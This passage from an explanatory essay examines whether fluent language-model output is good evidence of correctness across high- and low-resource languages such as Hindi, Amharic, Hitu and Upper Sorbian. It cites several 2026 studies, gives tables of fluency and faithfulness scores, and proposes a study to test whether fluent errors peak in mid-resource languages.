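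The study did not compare the factual accuracy of the fluent model and the one tuned on translations, so it does not show that better prose came with more errors. But if this kind of training makes right and wrong answers equally fluent, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1 and fluency becomes weaker evidence of correctness. The method also needs enough native text to teach the model to write well. Norwegian has enough, but many African languages may not.

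Models that write fluently can also be poor at spotting grammatical errors. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models on finding such errors in sentences that linguists had written in 30 languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and models usually erred by accepting faulty sentences. The linguists had picked sentences that were hard for leading models, so scores would be higher on ordinary text.

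### Languages in which fluency collapses

In the smallest languages, models often cannot write fluently. For *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) had three inexpensive commercial models write short texts in six Southeast Asian languages. Two people per language rated the fluency of the texts from 1 to 5. The prompt gave either a topic alone or a topic with three examples by a native speaker and 300 dictionary words to choose from. The table shows the fluency ratings for 15-word sentences and, for texts of all lengths, the share of words that did not appear in a dictionary of the language.

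| Language | Fluency, topic only | Fluency, with help | Off-target words, topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.95 | 4.91 | 3% |
| Vietnamese | 4.74 | 4.02 | 2% |
| Javanese | 4.24 | 3.73 | 25% |
| Minangkabau | 3.56 | 4.02 | 37% |
| Acehnese | 2.85 | 3.89 | 41% |
| Hitu | 1.66 | 2.87 | 84% |

Without help, most of the words in the Hitu texts were not Hitu, and a speaker would hardly mistake such a text for a competent answer. The 84% is probably somewhat too high, because the Hitu dictionary has only 1,347 entries, compared with 71,017 for Indonesian, and must lack many real words. With help, the share of off-target words in Hitu fell to 6%, but that is partly because the prompt supplied words from the same dictionary. The fluency ratings avoid this problem and show the same decline from Indonesian to Hitu. (A model that rated the Hitu texts scored them 1.2 points higher than people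 did.)

Sinanta and colleagues showed that a word list and a few examples can make a model's Hitu text much more fluent without giving the model any facts about the world. They did not ask factual questions, so their results do not measure accuracy, but a chatbot that used this method could replace obviously broken answers with more plausible ones that are still wrong.

Text can also be correct without being fluent. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to express short lists of facts in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for fluency and for faithfulness to the list.

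Upper Sorbian accounted for a quarter of the texts but 50.4% of those that were faithful but disfluent. In Upper Sorbian, the two largest models averaged 4.85 for faithfulness and 3.53 for fluency. A reader who dismissed the models' clumsy Upper Sorbian would usually have rejected accurate information.

The smaller models lost faithfulness as well:

| Models | Faithfulness, English | Faithfulness, Upper Sorbian |
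|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.97 | 4.85 |
| Medium | 4.94 | 4.29 |
| Small | 4.70 | 1.43 |

Besides made-up content, the faithfulness scale penalised texts that were in the wrong language or copied the list unchanged, and a reader would notice both of these faults. The small models' score of 1.43 therefore does not mean that they made up nearly everything.

The Upper Sorbian scores are less certain than the others. None of the people who checked the judge, Kimi K3, spoke the language, although their Czech and Slovak helped them follow the facts. Kimi K3 was also about half a point stricter on fluency than they were. Because the models received the facts, the test measures how well they expressed information in Upper Sorbian, not their factual knowledge.

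### Does the cue fail worst in the middle?

Models write English well and are often right, while in Hitu they can barely write. This suggests a hypothesis: fluency misleads most in languages between these extremes, where models write well but know little. The number of fluent errors per question is

$$\text{fluent errors}=(1-a)\,f_w$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $f_w$ is the share of wrong answers that are fluent. As the amount of text in a language grows, errors become rarer but more of them are fluent. If models learn to write a language before they learn to answer accurately in it, fluent errors will peak somewhere in the middle.

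Krause and colleagues' trivia test of GPT-3.5 shows such a peak. The table converts their results into counts per 1,000 questions. It uses readability as a proxy for fluency and assumes that all English and Hindi answers, and all correct Amharic answers, were readable.

| | English | Hindi | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 831 | 130 | 5 |
| Readable wrong answers | 169 | 870 | 275 |
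| Unreadable answers | 0 | 0 | 720 |
| Share of readable answers that are right | 83% | 13% | 2% |

Hindi had by far the most readable errors, as the hypothesis predicts, but a readable answer was least likely to be right in Amharic. Whether readability misleads most in the middle of the resource range therefore depends on whether the risk is measured by the number of readable errors or by the chance that a readable answer is wrong.

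The evidence for a general pattern is thin, since it comes from three languages and one obsolete model. Guerreiro and colleagues found something similar when they tested whether small changes to English sentences, such as misspellings, made ChatGPT's translations collapse. The translations collapsed more often in medium-resource languages (0.18%) than in low-resource ones (0.06%). However, these failures were rare, and many were refusals or translations into the wrong language, which would not have fooled a reader.

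The hypothesis also assumes that fluency comes before competence, which is not always true. The large models conveyed facts in Upper Sorbian better than they wrote it, and Qwen 2.5 understood Norwegian better than it wrote it. The order seems to depend on the model's training as well as the amount of text, so different models could have their peaks in different languages.

Any peak will also move as models improve. Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, and that the gap between low-resource and other languages is narrowing with successive models. Claude Fable 5.2 already does almost as well in Yorùbá as in English on translated exam questions. For the strongest models, the languages most at risk may now be ones such as Minangkabau or Acehnese, in which the cheaper models tested by Sinanta and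 colleagues write passably but not well. No study appears to have measured how often fluent answers in those languages are wrong.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could ask one model the same factual questions in perhaps ten languages, from Indonesian to Hitu. The answers would need to be a few sentences long so that raters could judge their fluency. Native speakers would rate each answer without knowing whether it was right, and other people would check the facts. The results would give a likelihood ratio and a count of fluent errors for each language.

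Good prose is a poor guide to correctness in English too when the question concerns something that models know little about. Models write very well in English, but when asked in English about Nigerian statistics, the eight models that Afolabi and colleagues tested answered only 20% of the questions correctly.
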